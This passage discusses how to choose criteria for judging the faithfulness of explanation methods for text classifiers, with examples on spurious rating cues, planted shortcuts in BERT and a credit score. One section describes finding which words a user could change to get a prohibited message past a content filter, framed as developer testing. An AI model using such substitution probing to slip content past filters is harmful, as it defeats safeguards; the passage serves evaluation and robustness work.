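The two views are compatible for removal tests. Success under one removal operator is relevant to someone who only wants to know how the model behaves when certain words are missing, but it doesn't make a method faithful in general.

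However, some criteria fail whatever the explanation is used for. Logic trap 3 is the inference that explanations of similar inputs must be inaccurate if they differ. This inference is invalid when the model relies on different features for those inputs. A user might still want consistent explanations, but consistency is a different requirement from faithfulness. Checking whether deleting one token changes the prediction will usually produce ties, so this criterion can't distinguish most explanations even when it tests the relevant claim.

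Choosing a criterion by purpose can also be abused. A developer who sees the scores first can pick the criterion on which a favoured method scores best, then find a use that justifies it. Stating the use and the three components before running the tests would make this harder.

### Finding a spurious cue

Suppose a developer suspects that a film-review classifier relies on ratings such as "8 / 10" in the text. The explanation should identify the tokens the model used, even if they look irrelevant to a person. Comprehensiveness suits this use because removing a cue the model depends on should lower the model's score for its original prediction.

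But the test can miss a cue when the rest of the text supports the same label. Suppose a favourable review containing "8 / 10" scores 0.99 for "positive" and 0.97 with the rating removed, so the rating's comprehensiveness is 0.02. Suppose a hostile review with the same rating scores 0.95, and 0.10 with the rating removed, so the comprehensiveness is 0.85. The model may use the rating in both cases, but removing it has little effect in the favourable review because the remaining text also supports "positive".

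The same would happen with planted shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues assigned the new labels at random, so about half matched the text's original sentiment. In those texts, the model would probably make the same prediction without the planted tokens, and comprehensiveness would give the correct rationale a score near zero. A developer should therefore test on texts where the suspected cue and the content disagree. Bastings and colleagues also tried texts in which the shortcut contradicted the original label, and got similar results for the explanation methods.

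The removal should cover the whole cue, since "8" may mean little without "/ 10". Replacing "8 / 10" with "2 / 10" is a useful further check because the review still reads naturally, which reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs. If the prediction changes, the model reacts to the rating.

Sensitivity is less suitable because it can favour words that an attacker could exploit but that did not contribute to the prediction, such as "hate" in a positive review. Methods that do well on it can still be useful. VaGrad, for example, was the best at finding planted shortcuts in BERT, so a developer who doesn't yet know the shortcut should choose an explanation method by planting a similar one in the same kind of model.

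### Finding words whose alteration would flip a decision

A developer of a content filter may instead want to know which words a user could change to get a prohibited message past it. Sensitivity fits this use because it measures the smallest change to the selected words that alters the decision. Comprehensiveness would miss words that contribute little or nothing to the current score but could alter the decision if changed.

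The sensitivity score is only a first step because it is based on changes to embeddings, while people can change only the words they type. The developer should therefore replace the selected tokens with real words and count how often the filter's decision changes. If the result matters for security, the developer should also try replacing words outside the rationale, since the explanation may have missed some that change the decision more easily.

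When users can only delete words, the share of tokens that must be deleted to change the prediction is a better criterion. In Chan and colleagues' study, it had lower diagnosticity than comprehensiveness, meaning it was worse at separating real explanations from random ones, but it measures what the developer needs to know. A general ranking by diagnosticity doesn't account for such uses.

Factors that act together also matter when explaining what would flip a decision. Suppose the credit applicant's risk score is 3.5 above the limit for approval. Correcting the credit-use figure lowers the score by 4, which is enough on its own. Correcting missed payments lowers it by 3 and correcting enquiries lowers it by 2.5, so these two corrections are enough only together. An applicant who can correct only one entry therefore needs to know about credit use.
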